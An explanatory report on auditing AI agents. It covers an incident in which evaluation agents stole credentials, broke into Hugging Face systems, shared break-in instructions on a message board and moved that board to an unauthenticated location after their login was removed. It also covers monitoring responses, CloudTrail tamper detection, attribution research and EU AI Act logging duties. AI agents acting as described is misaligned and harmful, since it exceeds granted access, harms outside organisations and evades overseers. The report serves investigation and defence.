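| Requests through Artifactory and the web cache | Time, destination and outcome | Many agents used one credential |
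| Files in the outside storage account | What the agents had stolen or prepared | Only what they chose to put there |

The shared credential creates the same gap as a shared role. OpenAI had given many test environments the same Artifactory login, so a request made with it could have come from any of them. After the outage, OpenAI removed that login from new test runs. The agents then moved their message board to a part of Artifactory that needed no login, which is worse for an investigator.

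The transcripts could fill this gap because each belonged to a known run of a known model. For instance, OpenAI was able to report that a GPT-5.6 agent took a stolen credential from the message board and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset at Hugging Face. Hugging Face's records of that read would presumably show who owned the credential, but OpenAI's transcript is needed to identify the agent and where it got the credential.

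OpenAI also searched the transcripts of earlier training and test runs and found a few more outside accounts that agents had used in other evaluations. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three intrusions by its own models. OpenAI's announcement may have prompted Anthropic to search its past runs too, though the timing is weak evidence for that. In such a search, the developer knows which agent it is investigating and has to work out whose systems the agent entered, whereas Hugging Face had to work out who had entered its own systems.

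### OpenAI's changes to monitoring

OpenAI is extending its monitoring of models' written reasoning and aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. The monitors also check tool calls and sequences of actions. When a monitor flags worrying behavior, the system should notify staff within 30 minutes, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour.

Those people then have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This looks like the most useful of the changes because it addresses what went wrong on 27 June. Responders will need a reason to let a run continue, rather than a reason to stop it. OpenAI is also working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page.

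OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but the company built the system after studying this incident, so catching it is an easy test. A harder test would be to run the monitor on incidents its designers hadn't seen, and count the false alarms as well. If it sends 50 false alarms a week, the 30-minute rule probably won't last.

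OpenAI is also setting a common standard for monitoring identity, network and administrative activity in all its research environments. It is adding sensors to individual machines, and decoys that should raise an alert when an agent touches one.

### Cloud audit trails

Neither OpenAI's technical report nor Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July mentions CloudTrail. The closest reference is the alert of 19 July about "identity-related API call activity". CloudTrail would record such calls on AWS, but OpenAI doesn't name the service that recorded these. Its systems may also have spanned more than one cloud. The report gives one server an ID in EC2's format, while the OpenAI talk quoted by Willison mentions Azure Key Vault, a Microsoft service that an AWS trail wouldn't cover.

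At Hugging Face, the agents took temporary credentials from the EC2 metadata service, so at least part of the intrusion happened on AWS. If they used those credentials to call AWS services, CloudTrail could have recorded the calls under the server's role. But many of their actions were shell commands, requests to Kubernetes and changes to datasets, which are not AWS API calls. A company in the same position would also need its Kubernetes audit logs and application logs.

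CloudTrail also couldn't have identified OpenAI, because source identity and session tags describe a company's own agents. When someone else's agent uses a stolen role, the event contains the victim's role name and the network address of the machine the agent is working from.

Dubach argues that each party needs logs that let the others reconstruct the sequence of events. For a company that runs agents, this mainly means recording every outgoing request with its destination, its time in UTC and any request ID that came back. An agent's operator and an AWS customer could then use the request ID to match a call across their logs. Two companies could also compare hashes of stolen access tokens to find a match without sending each other working credentials.

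### Where the accounts differ

Two accounts also make it possible to find mistakes. Hugging Face has corrected its timeline several times. An early version, quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, stated that five datasets contained solutions to the benchmark. The later version quoted by Schneier states only that the datasets' names and files suggest a connection. The change is sensible because a record of someone opening a file proves access but not what the file contained.

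Accounts of OpenAI's response on 5 July also differ. Willison's notes on the company's talk at the Black Hat security conference say that OpenAI deleted the agents' messages, while the technical report says that it preserved Artifactory's storage. OpenAI may have kept a copy and cleared the live service. Without a copy, deleting the messages would have destroyed the best record of how the agents had cooperated up to then.

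The companies' times for 9 July are harder to reconcile. According to Hugging Face's timeline, as both Dubach and noze report it, the agents were running commands with full control of the sandbox at 04:01 UTC. OpenAI's table of events has them first running code there at 08:30 and first gaining full control at 11:34. Hugging Face's time seems more likely to be right, because the company had logs from the sandbox itself, and OpenAI's own table shows that instructions for breaking in were on the message board by 03:32. OpenAI may have listed only what it could confirm from its side. The raw logs should settle the question, because if the agents sent the 04:01 command through Artifactory, OpenAI ought to have a record of an outgoing request at that time.

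## Would the record hold up? The Auditable Agents study

Raw logs could settle the dispute over 9 July only if they contain the relevant events and nobody has changed them since. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in April, sets out what an agent's record needs before anyone can rely on it.

*Auditable Agents* distinguishes accountability, auditability and auditing. A system is accountable if an auditor can work out whether an agent followed the rules and who is responsible if it didn't. A system is auditable if it keeps enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to do that, and auditing is reconstructing events from the evidence. The paper's central claim is that no agent system can be accountable without being auditable.

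### Five conditions

An audit should produce a verdict with five parts: the action, its context, whether it followed a stated policy, who was responsible, and what protects the record from changes. Each part depends on one condition. Suppose the archiving agent `tidy-up` searches for old invoices, gets Ben's approval and deletes ten files. Its own log, a plain text file, records the search and the deletions but not the approval.

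| Condition | Auditor's question | Measure | `tidy-up`'s log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions recorded, and share of the needed fields kept for each | 10 of 10 deletions; 3 of 4 fields, with the file version missing |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of phases recorded, and the length of the missing ones | 2 of 3 phases; one step missing |
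| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | Share of rules that the record can decide | 1 of 2 |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a full chain back to the person who started them | 0 of 10; entries name the agent but not Ben |
| Evidence integrity | Is the evidence trustworthy? | A level from 0 to 3 | 0; the agent can edit the file |

The example has two rules: `tidy-up` may delete only from the archive folder, and a person must approve each deletion. The file names are enough to check the first rule. The second is undecidable, which the paper treats as a third possible result alongside "comply" and "violate". If a rule depends on a field that is missing from all the relevant entries, more entries of the same kind won't make it decidable. The paper covers only rules that a program can check, which excludes a rule against revealing a customer's identity.

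Integrity has four levels: no protection (0), a log that accepts only additions (1), entries linked by hashes (2) and digitally signed entries (3). Poor integrity undermines the other four conditions, because someone could have altered a log that looks complete.

A run counts as auditable when every main measure reaches a threshold that the operator chooses. Nian and colleagues give no guidance on choosing one, so two companies could reach opposite conclusions about the same log. The measures also need a count of everything the agent did, which researchers have in a test but investigators usually lack. If `tidy-up` had deleted 12 files and logged only 10 of the deletions, an investigator with only the log could still score it 10 out of 10.

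The paper rates 11 earlier works against the five conditions and finds none that meets them all. Lifecycle coverage and integrity are the most neglected, and only two works protect records against undetected changes. Tools that block actions at runtime, such as AgentSpec, keep no lasting audit record. A survey of 17 monitoring tools offers no mechanism for attribution or integrity. The closest match, by Ojewale and colleagues, links its records with hashes but tracks a model's training and deployment rather than an agent's tool calls. The paper's authors assigned the ratings themselves and didn't rate CloudTrail or similar cloud services.

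### The three experiments

The first piece of evidence comes from *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026), which describes a scanner of the same name that reads an agent's code and settings without running them. A scan of six open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, produced 617 security findings. The scanner rated 269 as critical and put 134 in its highest confidence tier. About 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from a model.

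These findings are weak evidence about logging, because a program can have an unsafe tool and still log every call to it. Nian and colleagues present them only as a proxy, arguing that projects without basic security are unlikely to produce trustworthy records.

The count of 617 is also uncertain. When a later version of the scanner checked an AI assistant called OpenClaw, automatic sorting marked 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives. At the same rate, only about 60 of the 617 would remain, though the six projects may be quite different from OpenClaw. In Zhang and colleagues' own benchmark, the scanner found 40 of 42 known flaws with six false alarms. But the scanner found no validated vulnerabilities in Langflow, a platform for building agents, according to *AgentLens* (2026).

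The second experiment tested whether checking and recording every tool call is practical. Aegis, written by some of the same researchers, intercepts each call before it runs and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It signs a record of each call and links the records with hashes. In the test, it blocked all 48 attacks and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median added delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the delays were no longer than 23.1 milliseconds.

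That delay hardly matters next to a model call, which takes 1 to 30 seconds. The blocking result is less certain. The 48 attacks were not a random sample, and even if they had been, a perfect score would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 6%. The false alarms could also become a nuisance, since `tidy-up` would have about 11 harmless calls flagged in a busy minute of 900 calls. Aegis records which program made the call and in which session, but not the full chain of agents and people behind it.

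The third experiment tested how much an auditor can recover after the logs are gone. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method in which each agent has a secret key that slightly shifts its choice of words. An auditor who has all the keys scores each stretch of text against them to find where one agent's writing ends and another's begins. With four to six agents arranged in a chain, star or tree, the method assigned 82% to 87% of the tokens to the right agent. It also recovered most of the order in which the agents had written, with a similarity score of 0.912 to 0.949 out of 1.

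The results were much worse on a second set of transcripts from which the researchers had removed the agents' names. Agent-level attribution was correct in 21.51% to 24.45% of cases, compared with 0% to 4.17% for other methods. This is better, but still far too unreliable to blame anyone. The method also requires agents to cooperate and mark their text in advance. It would not help with a deleted invoice, because a deletion leaves no text to analyse.

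Nian and colleagues acknowledge that all three experiments use their own tools and that none is a complete audit of a deployed system. They also studied only open-source projects, while the companies with the most to lose often run private ones.

### The five conditions applied to AWS

The ratings below are this report's own, based on the conditions in *Auditable Agents*. The paper doesn't assess AWS's records, and some of the ratings are debatable. They are for a setup with CloudTrail data events, model invocation logging and traces all turned on.

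| Condition | CloudTrail | Model invocation log | CloudWatch traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | Good for AWS requests, which have a time, operation and usually parameters; none for commands on the agent's own machine | Weak, because it shows what the model requested, not what ran | Good if the developer records tool arguments and results |
| Lifecycle coverage | Weak, because nothing marks where a task, retry or approval begins | Partial, because later prompts usually repeat earlier steps | Good for instrumented steps; sampling and missing instrumentation leave gaps |
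| Policy checkability | Good for rules about roles, operations and files; poor for rules about approval | Partial, because it has the instructions but may lack the approval | Partial, because approvals appear only if the program adds them |
| Responsibility attribution | Partial: the role session, and the user if the company sets a source identity | Partial: the role session, and the user if the program adds a tag | Partial: the agent and conversation, and the user if the program adds one |
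| Evidence integrity | Strong for a trail with validation on, because AWS signs the digests | Weak by default, because the entries have no signed digests | Weak by default, because the agent's own program supplies the content |

CloudTrail would rate level 3 for integrity, since anyone with the public key can check AWS's signature. The exception would be a dispute with Amazon itself, such as the one over Kiro, because the company that signs the logs would also be a party to it.

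### Log file validation

To help protect its log files, CloudTrail hashes every one it delivers, according to AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity*. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. CloudTrail uses SHA-256, which produces 64-character hashes, and in practice any change to a file changes its hash. Once an hour, CloudTrail also delivers a digest file that lists the past hour's log files with their hashes.

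CloudTrail signs the digest with a private key that AWS holds for that Region. The investigator can check the signature with the matching public key but can't use that key to create a new signature. Each digest also contains the hash and signature of the previous one, so the digests form a chain (AWS, *CloudTrail digest file structure*).

Here is an invented chain for the night of the deletion in the invoice bucket, with hashes shortened to four characters. File B contains the DeleteObject event from 02:14.

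| Digest | Hour (UTC) | Log files and their hashes | Hash of the previous digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 01:00–02:00 | A `4e1f` | `c8d0` |
| 2 | 02:00–03:00 | B `9c27`, C `51d8` | `77ab` |
| 3 | 03:00–04:00 | D `b06a` | `e3f4` |

The investigator runs AWS's `validate-logs` command, which starts with the newest digest and works backwards. It checks each digest's location and signature, then the hash of every log file on its list. This is how it would expose four attempts to hide the deletion:

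| Attempt | What the command finds | Message |
|---|---|---|
| Change the session name in file B | B's hash is now `2a90`, not `9c27` | "hash value doesn't match" |
| Delete file B | Digest 2 still lists it | "not found" |
| Change B and put its new hash in digest 2 | Digest 2 no longer fits its signature | "signature verification failed" |
| Delete both B and digest 2 | Digest 3 still refers to digest 2 | "not found", for the digest |

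In the last two cases, the command can't validate file C either, although nobody tampered with it. The summary line is easy to misread because the log file count apparently leaves out the files that a failed digest listed. In AWS's sample output, one of 23 digests fails, yet the result for log files is "63/63 log files valid". An investigator should therefore look at the digest count first.

The command works on one Region at a time and only on files in their original location. It also ignores files that no digest lists, so it wouldn't flag a forged log added to the bucket. In verbose mode it prints the name of every file it checks, and the forged log would be missing from that output.

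AWS's *Enabling log file integrity validation for CloudTrail* explains that validation is on by default for new trails created in the console but optional for those created on the command line. Turning off validation, or stopping or deleting the trail, breaks the chain of digest files. When validation restarts, the first digest has empty fields where the link to the previous one should be. CloudTrail doesn't create digests for the gap afterward, so an investigator should find out who caused it.

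### What a valid log can't show

Validation detects only changes made to log files after delivery. If data event logging was off when the invoices disappeared, every log file could pass the check and none would record the deletions. CloudTrail also delivers a signed digest for an hour with no log files, but this proves only that it delivered no logs for that hour, and the agent could still have been active.

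A valid file can also contain a false statement. If the backend reused Ben's session for Chloe, the file would list actions taken for Chloe under Ben's name, and AWS would still sign it.

A failed check shows that a file has changed but not what it originally contained. To recover the original, the company needs a copy that nobody could alter.

### Write-once storage and a separate account

S3's Object Lock can keep such a copy in the same bucket by locking one version of a file. In compliance mode, according to AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock*, no one, including the account's root user, can delete that version before the lock expires, except by deleting the whole AWS account. In governance mode, people with a special permission can override the lock. The S3 console includes the override in its requests by default, so an administrator with that permission could delete a locked log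 without noticing the lock.

Even in compliance mode, someone can upload a new version of a file under the same name or add a delete marker that makes the file appear deleted. `validate-logs` might then report the file as changed or missing, although the original version is still stored. An investigator should list all versions of a file before concluding that the evidence is lost.

Object Lock works for any file in S3, including model invocation logs and exported traces. Trend Micro's *Enable deletion protection for model invocation log storage* recommends either Object Lock or versioning with MFA Delete, which requires a second authentication factor to delete a version permanently. How long to lock the files depends partly on legal retention periods. During an investigation, a company can add a legal hold, which lasts until someone with the right permission removes it.

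The lock doesn't stop an agent from turning off future logging. To prevent that, AWS recommends separate accounts. An organization trail, which member accounts can't switch off, can send every account's events to a bucket in a log archive account. According to AWS, the other member accounts can't read the trail's log files by default. AWS's *Security OU* arrangement keeps the logs in a different account from the one used to manage the trail.

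This protects the log from an agent only if the agent has no role in either of those accounts or in the organization's management account. AWS also warns that its CloudTrail full-access policy lets a user turn off or reconfigure auditing, so an agent shouldn't have that policy in any account.

### Is blocking more important than auditing?

Even a perfect record won't bring back the invoices. A company with limited time might therefore prefer to spend it on stopping bad actions, especially since some of the intrusions described earlier did their main damage before an alert could arrive.

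Nian and colleagues agree that blocking matters but argue that people still need a record to explain blocked actions, trace allowed ones, and find out who approved exceptions. They also argue that blocking and recording are compatible, because a program like Aegis can do both with a delay of a few milliseconds.

The reply is convincing for actions that the rules allow. If `tidy-up` deletes the wrong invoices from the right folder, a blocker would let it through as an ordinary deletion, and only the record can show what went wrong. The reply is less convincing about priorities. For files with no backup, requiring approval before deletion seems more valuable than a better log of the loss, and a company that can do only one should probably start with approval.

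*No Decision Without a Record* (2026) examines a stricter design, in which the system decides whether to allow a tool call only if it can record the decision. The record includes the call's input, the result of each rule, the policy version and an ID that links the record to the request. A logging failure could therefore also stop the agents. That risk seems acceptable for deletions and payments, but perhaps not for an agent that only answers questions.

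### When several agents contribute to one harm

A complete and unaltered log can still leave the blame unclear. Suppose `tidy-up` deletes a folder of invoices because of a faulty instruction, and `invoice-helper`, which has the same instruction, would probably have deleted it a minute later. A common test of whether an agent caused harm is whether the harm would have happened without it. Here it probably would have, so the test mostly rules out `tidy-up` as the cause, even though it deleted the folder.

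In August, Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, proposed a way to attribute such harm by degrees. They call the deliberate use of this problem "attribution laundering", in which someone spreads an act over interchangeable agents until no single one seems to matter. Their remedy is to replay the incident many times from recorded inputs, leaving out different agents. The effect of an agent is how much its absence reduces the chance of harm. Invented replays of the invoice case might give:

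| Agents left out | Replays in which the files are deleted | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | |
| `tidy-up` | 80% | 0.2 |
| `invoice-helper` | 100% | 0 |
| Both | 0% | 1 |

To find the cause, the investigator considers what would have happened without `tidy-up`, keeping `invoice-helper` as it was in the real run, where it did nothing. The files survive, so `tidy-up` is a cause. `invoice-helper` is not, because the files still disappear when it is left out and `tidy-up` repeats its recorded actions.

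A second figure, the synergy residual, compares the effect of removing all the agents with the sum of their separate effects:

(1 − (0.2 + 0)) / 1 = 0.8

A value near 1 means no agent was decisive alone. If `invoice-helper` had given `tidy-up` the order, removing either agent would have saved the files, so the residual would be (1 − 2) / 1 = −1.

The Shapley value then divides responsibility by averaging what each agent's removal adds over every order of removal. Removing `tidy-up` adds 0.2 if it goes first and 1 if it goes second, an average of 0.6. For `invoice-helper` the figures are 0 and 0.8, an average of 0.4. Many people would object to giving 40% of the responsibility to an agent that never touched the files. Sardianos and colleagues intend the figures as evidence rather than a verdict, and cite a study in which no formal measure consistently matched human judgements.

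They also limit what an investigator may claim from each kind of evidence:

| Tier | Evidence | Permitted claim |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A narrative based on the trace | A hypothesis |
| E1 | A sealed record with proof that it is unaltered and complete | What the record contains |
| E2 | E1 plus replays | What caused the harm |
| E3 | E2 plus independent records from separately controlled systems | Which person or company is answerable |

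On a strict reading, even a validated CloudTrail log falls short of E1, because validation doesn't prove that the log is complete. Under HANSARD, recorders that the agents don't control would number every model call, tool call, message, memory change and delegation, so a missing entry would leave a gap in the numbering. But an action taken through a channel without a recorder would leave no gap.

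Sardianos and colleagues haven't built or tested HANSARD, which they call "an architecture, not a system". They don't know what it would cost to run or how the residual behaves when agents are partly interchangeable. Companies also run spare agents for reliability, which could look like laundering. The number of replays grows quickly with the number of agents. An exact Shapley value for ten agents requires many runs of each of 1,024 possible combinations. A provider may also change a hosted model without notice. Replays may then no longer be valid evidence of what the original agents would have done, and Sardianos and colleagues advise making no causal claim.

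## A legal duty to keep logs: the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), some companies will have to keep logs of what their AI systems do, whereas HANSARD's tiers and the five conditions in *Auditable Agents* are voluntary. The duty applies to high-risk systems, whether or not they are agents. This legal category depends mostly on what a system is used for.

### What the law requires

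Article 12 concerns how a system is built. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so notes that someone writes up after an incident aren't enough. The log has to cover events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations where the system may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, or where someone has substantially modified it
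- helping the provider monitor the system after its release
- helping the deployer monitor the system in use

The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and releases it under their own name, and the deployer is whoever uses it in their work. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* suggests that a log of each model output and its inputs can serve all three purposes, because it helps to find inputs that cause bad behaviour, detect gradual changes and monitor daily operation.

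Article 12 specifies what a log must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in camera footage. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the company has to work out which events are relevant. Article 12 doesn't mention prompts, tool calls or protection against tampering. A log could apparently satisfy it and still have the lowest integrity rating in *Auditable Agents*, though the Act's separate cybersecurity rules may require more.

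Article 19 covers how long providers must keep the logs, and Article 26(6) does the same for deployers. Both apply only to logs under the provider's or deployer's control. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisor, reprints both articles in its record-keeping guide. The period must suit the system's purpose and be at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

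The provider must keep technical documentation much longer than logs, for ten years after the system goes on the market, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping*. An investigator looking into an incident four years later could therefore have a full description of the system's design but no record of what it did.

Providers must also give authorities access to the logs on request, as Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on providers* notes. EdLaw's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* lists maximum fines of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking most of the duties on providers and deployers.

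### Which agents the duties cover

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including recruitment, employee evaluation and access to education. An agent can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift, covered by the product laws listed in Annex I.

| Agent | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `invoice-helper`, which answers questions about payments | Very probably not | Not a listed use |
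| `tidy-up`, which archives and deletes files | Very probably not | Not a listed use |
| A coding assistant such as Kiro | Not in ordinary use | Writing code isn't a listed use |
| An agent that ranks job applicants | Yes | Recruitment is in Annex III |
| An agent that only converts CVs to one layout | Perhaps not | Article 6(3) exempts some narrow procedural tasks |

An agent could therefore delete all of a company's invoices without being subject to Article 12. The exemption in the last row doesn't apply to systems that profile people, and an agent that ranks applicants almost certainly does. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database.

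The company that trained the underlying model has different duties. Article 53 of the original Act, published by the Council of the EU, requires providers of general-purpose models to document their models, but not to log what other companies' agents do with them.

Under Article 25, a company can also become the provider of a high-risk system without building one, for example by setting a general-purpose office agent to rank job applicants. The company must then meet Article 12 itself. The original provider must help with information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk use. A company should therefore read a general-purpose agent's terms before using it in recruitment.

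### When the duties apply

The logging duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment of 8 July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. The stated reasons were delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. The wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26 didn't change. Many guides still have the old date, including *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026), which came out in April, before the amendment.

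Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption could be hard to apply to agents, because developers often change the model, tools or instructions, and it isn't obvious which of these changes would count as significant. A vendor that wants to rely on the exemption should keep a dated record of every version, which already involves most of the work of keeping a proper log.

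### An agent that screens job applicants

Suppose the invoice company buys an agent called `shortlist`, which reads job applications from an S3 bucket and ranks them for a recruiter. It runs on AgentCore in the company's AWS account. The vendor is the provider and the company is the deployer. The company has to keep the logs because they are in its account, and the vendor has to keep any copies it controls.

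If the vendor hosted the agent instead, the company might control almost none of the logs. Its duty to keep logs would then cover very little, but it would still need the records to answer a complaint, so the contract should let the company export them.

| Purpose of the log | What CloudTrail can show | What the agent's own logs have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | Refused requests, and reads of files unrelated to the vacancy | Low scores for everyone with a career break |
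| Finding modifications | When someone changed the agent's role or settings | Which instructions and model version ranked each applicant |
| Monitoring after release | The number of model calls and errors | Scores that drift from month to month |
| Monitoring in use | Which role session read which application | The score, the stated reasons and the recruiter's decision |

Even with data events turned on, it is unclear how far CloudTrail logs satisfy the Act. Articles 19 and 26(6) cover logs that the high-risk system itself generates, but AWS generates CloudTrail events. A regulator could treat the AWS services as part of the system, or treat CloudTrail as a separate record of the system's surroundings. It seems safest to design the agent's own logs to meet Article 12 and to use CloudTrail to check them.

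The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires a deployer that has reason to think the system presents a risk to suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. If `shortlist` gives low scores to everyone with a career break, the company can find out only if someone regularly compares the logged scores with the applications.

It is less clear how much the log must show about the recruiter. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that recording inputs, outputs and tool calls isn't enough to comply when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from confused roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. For example, the recruiter might approve 200 rejections in four minutes. A log of the agent's outputs would look normal, but the approval timestamps would show that the recruiter hadn't read the applications.

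This argument may go too far as legal interpretation. Article 12 requires logs to name the people who verified a result only for remote biometric identification, which suggests that lawmakers didn't mean to require this everywhere. The argument is still sound as practical advice, because recording who approved each rejection, and when, takes almost no effort.

### Why 90 days isn't enough

Suppose that on 4 January 2028 `shortlist` recommends rejecting an applicant. CloudTrail's free event history keeps that day's events for 90 days, until about 3 April. If CloudTrail events count as the system's logs, the company has to keep them for at least six months, until 4 July. It would then need a trail, and any rule that deletes the trail's files would have to be set to six months or longer.

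The same goes for prompts and traces. The retention periods AWS suggests for debugging and operational logs are both too short for the records that `shortlist` needs for Article 12, so those records belong with the compliance logs.

Six months may also be too short. Article 86 lets people ask for an explanation of certain decisions based on Annex III systems, and a rejected applicant may have longer than six months to bring a discrimination claim, depending on the country. When the same company made both the system and its underlying model, the EU's AI Office supervises the provider and can act on an infringement for up to five years. The amendment lets the office order the companies it supervises to retain data, but an order can't recover logs already deleted.

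### Personal data in the logs

A screening agent's logs contain a lot of personal data. If `shortlist` makes eight model calls per applicant and sends the CV each time, a vacancy with 400 applicants leaves 3,200 copies of CVs in the model invocation log. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires and gives people a right to have their data erased in some circumstances.

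The AI Act doesn't override the GDPR. Under Article 2(7), data protection law applies to personal data that companies process under the Act, and the six-month minimum applies unless that law provides otherwise. The minimum still matters when someone asks a company to erase their data, because the right to erasure has an exception for data that the company must keep by law. *AI Logging under the EU AI Act*, from datenschutz notizen, calls the six months a "legal baseline" for retention schedules.

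If the rejected applicant asks for erasure in February, the company can probably keep the log entries it needs for Article 26(6) until July. It has a weaker case for keeping eight copies of the CV, since Article 12 requires logging of relevant events rather than complete prompts. But if the company deleted everything except a score and an applicant number, nobody could test whether career breaks had lowered the scores.

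A company can reconcile the two laws by storing the CV once, in the recruitment system, and logging only its file version and hash. The log then identifies which CV the agent read, even after the company deletes the file. This works only if the company also limits the model invocation log, which would otherwise keep the full prompts.

A company can replace names in the log with codes, as with the invoice company's customers. Coded entries are still personal data as long as anyone can link them to a person, so they need a deletion date too. The company could keep full text for six months and coded entries for longer, and delete both automatically. If an applicant complains, it can suspend deletion of only that applicant's records.

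If the company locks its prompt logs in write-once storage for seven years, using Object Lock in compliance mode, it can't carry out a valid erasure request during that time without closing the whole AWS account. The lock should end when the retention period does. The company could also encrypt each applicant's text with a separate key and destroy the key when the text should be deleted. This makes the locked file unreadable, but a regulator might not always accept that as erasure.

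CloudTrail can hold personal data as well. If the application is stored as `anna-schmidt-cv.pdf`, the applicant's name appears in every data event for that file. Removing it from the trail's log files would make log validation fail. Storing applications under random identifiers avoids the problem.

The amended Act allows companies to process sensitive data, such as data on ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias, but only when strictly necessary and when other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the data's retention period has ended, whichever comes first. A company therefore can't use future bias checks to justify keeping such data in its logs indefinitely.

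It is best to settle all this before the agent starts work. Under Article 26(9), deployers must use the provider's information about the system when they carry out a data protection impact assessment that the GDPR requires. That assessment is a sensible place to record what each log contains and when the company will delete it.

### Guidance and draft standards

The 2026 Singapore Consensus covers more agents than the AI Act but has no legal force, and Bengio and colleagues write that it is "not a policy document". Its principles of traceable identity and auditability apply to autonomous agents generally, so they would cover `tidy-up` as well as `shortlist`. Bengio and colleagues divide responsibility among developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects. They also report that practices for multi-agent systems are less mature than some other practices.

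In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. According to Kurtz and Krawiecka, the framework doesn't list the risks specific to agents' identities. They report that NIST's cybersecurity centre began a project on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents in 2026, and they expect authoritative US standards to follow. That may be optimistic, since the project could end in practical advice without a formal standard. The project also addresses a different subject from the AI Act, because better agent identity would help establish which agent acted but not how long to keep the evidence.

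Technical standards should eventually make Article 12 more specific. In December 2025, AESIA listed two relevant drafts, an international standard on AI system logging (ISO/IEC 24970) that is also being drafted for adoption in Europe, and a European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. The standards bodies have submitted a later draft of the European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), for formal comment. This draft has separate parts on events for monitoring after release and events that help deployers monitor a system in use.

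A company that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has officially adopted for this purpose, is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Following a draft standard doesn't create that presumption. The European Commission must also publish guidance on monitoring after release, with a template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for Annex III systems begin.
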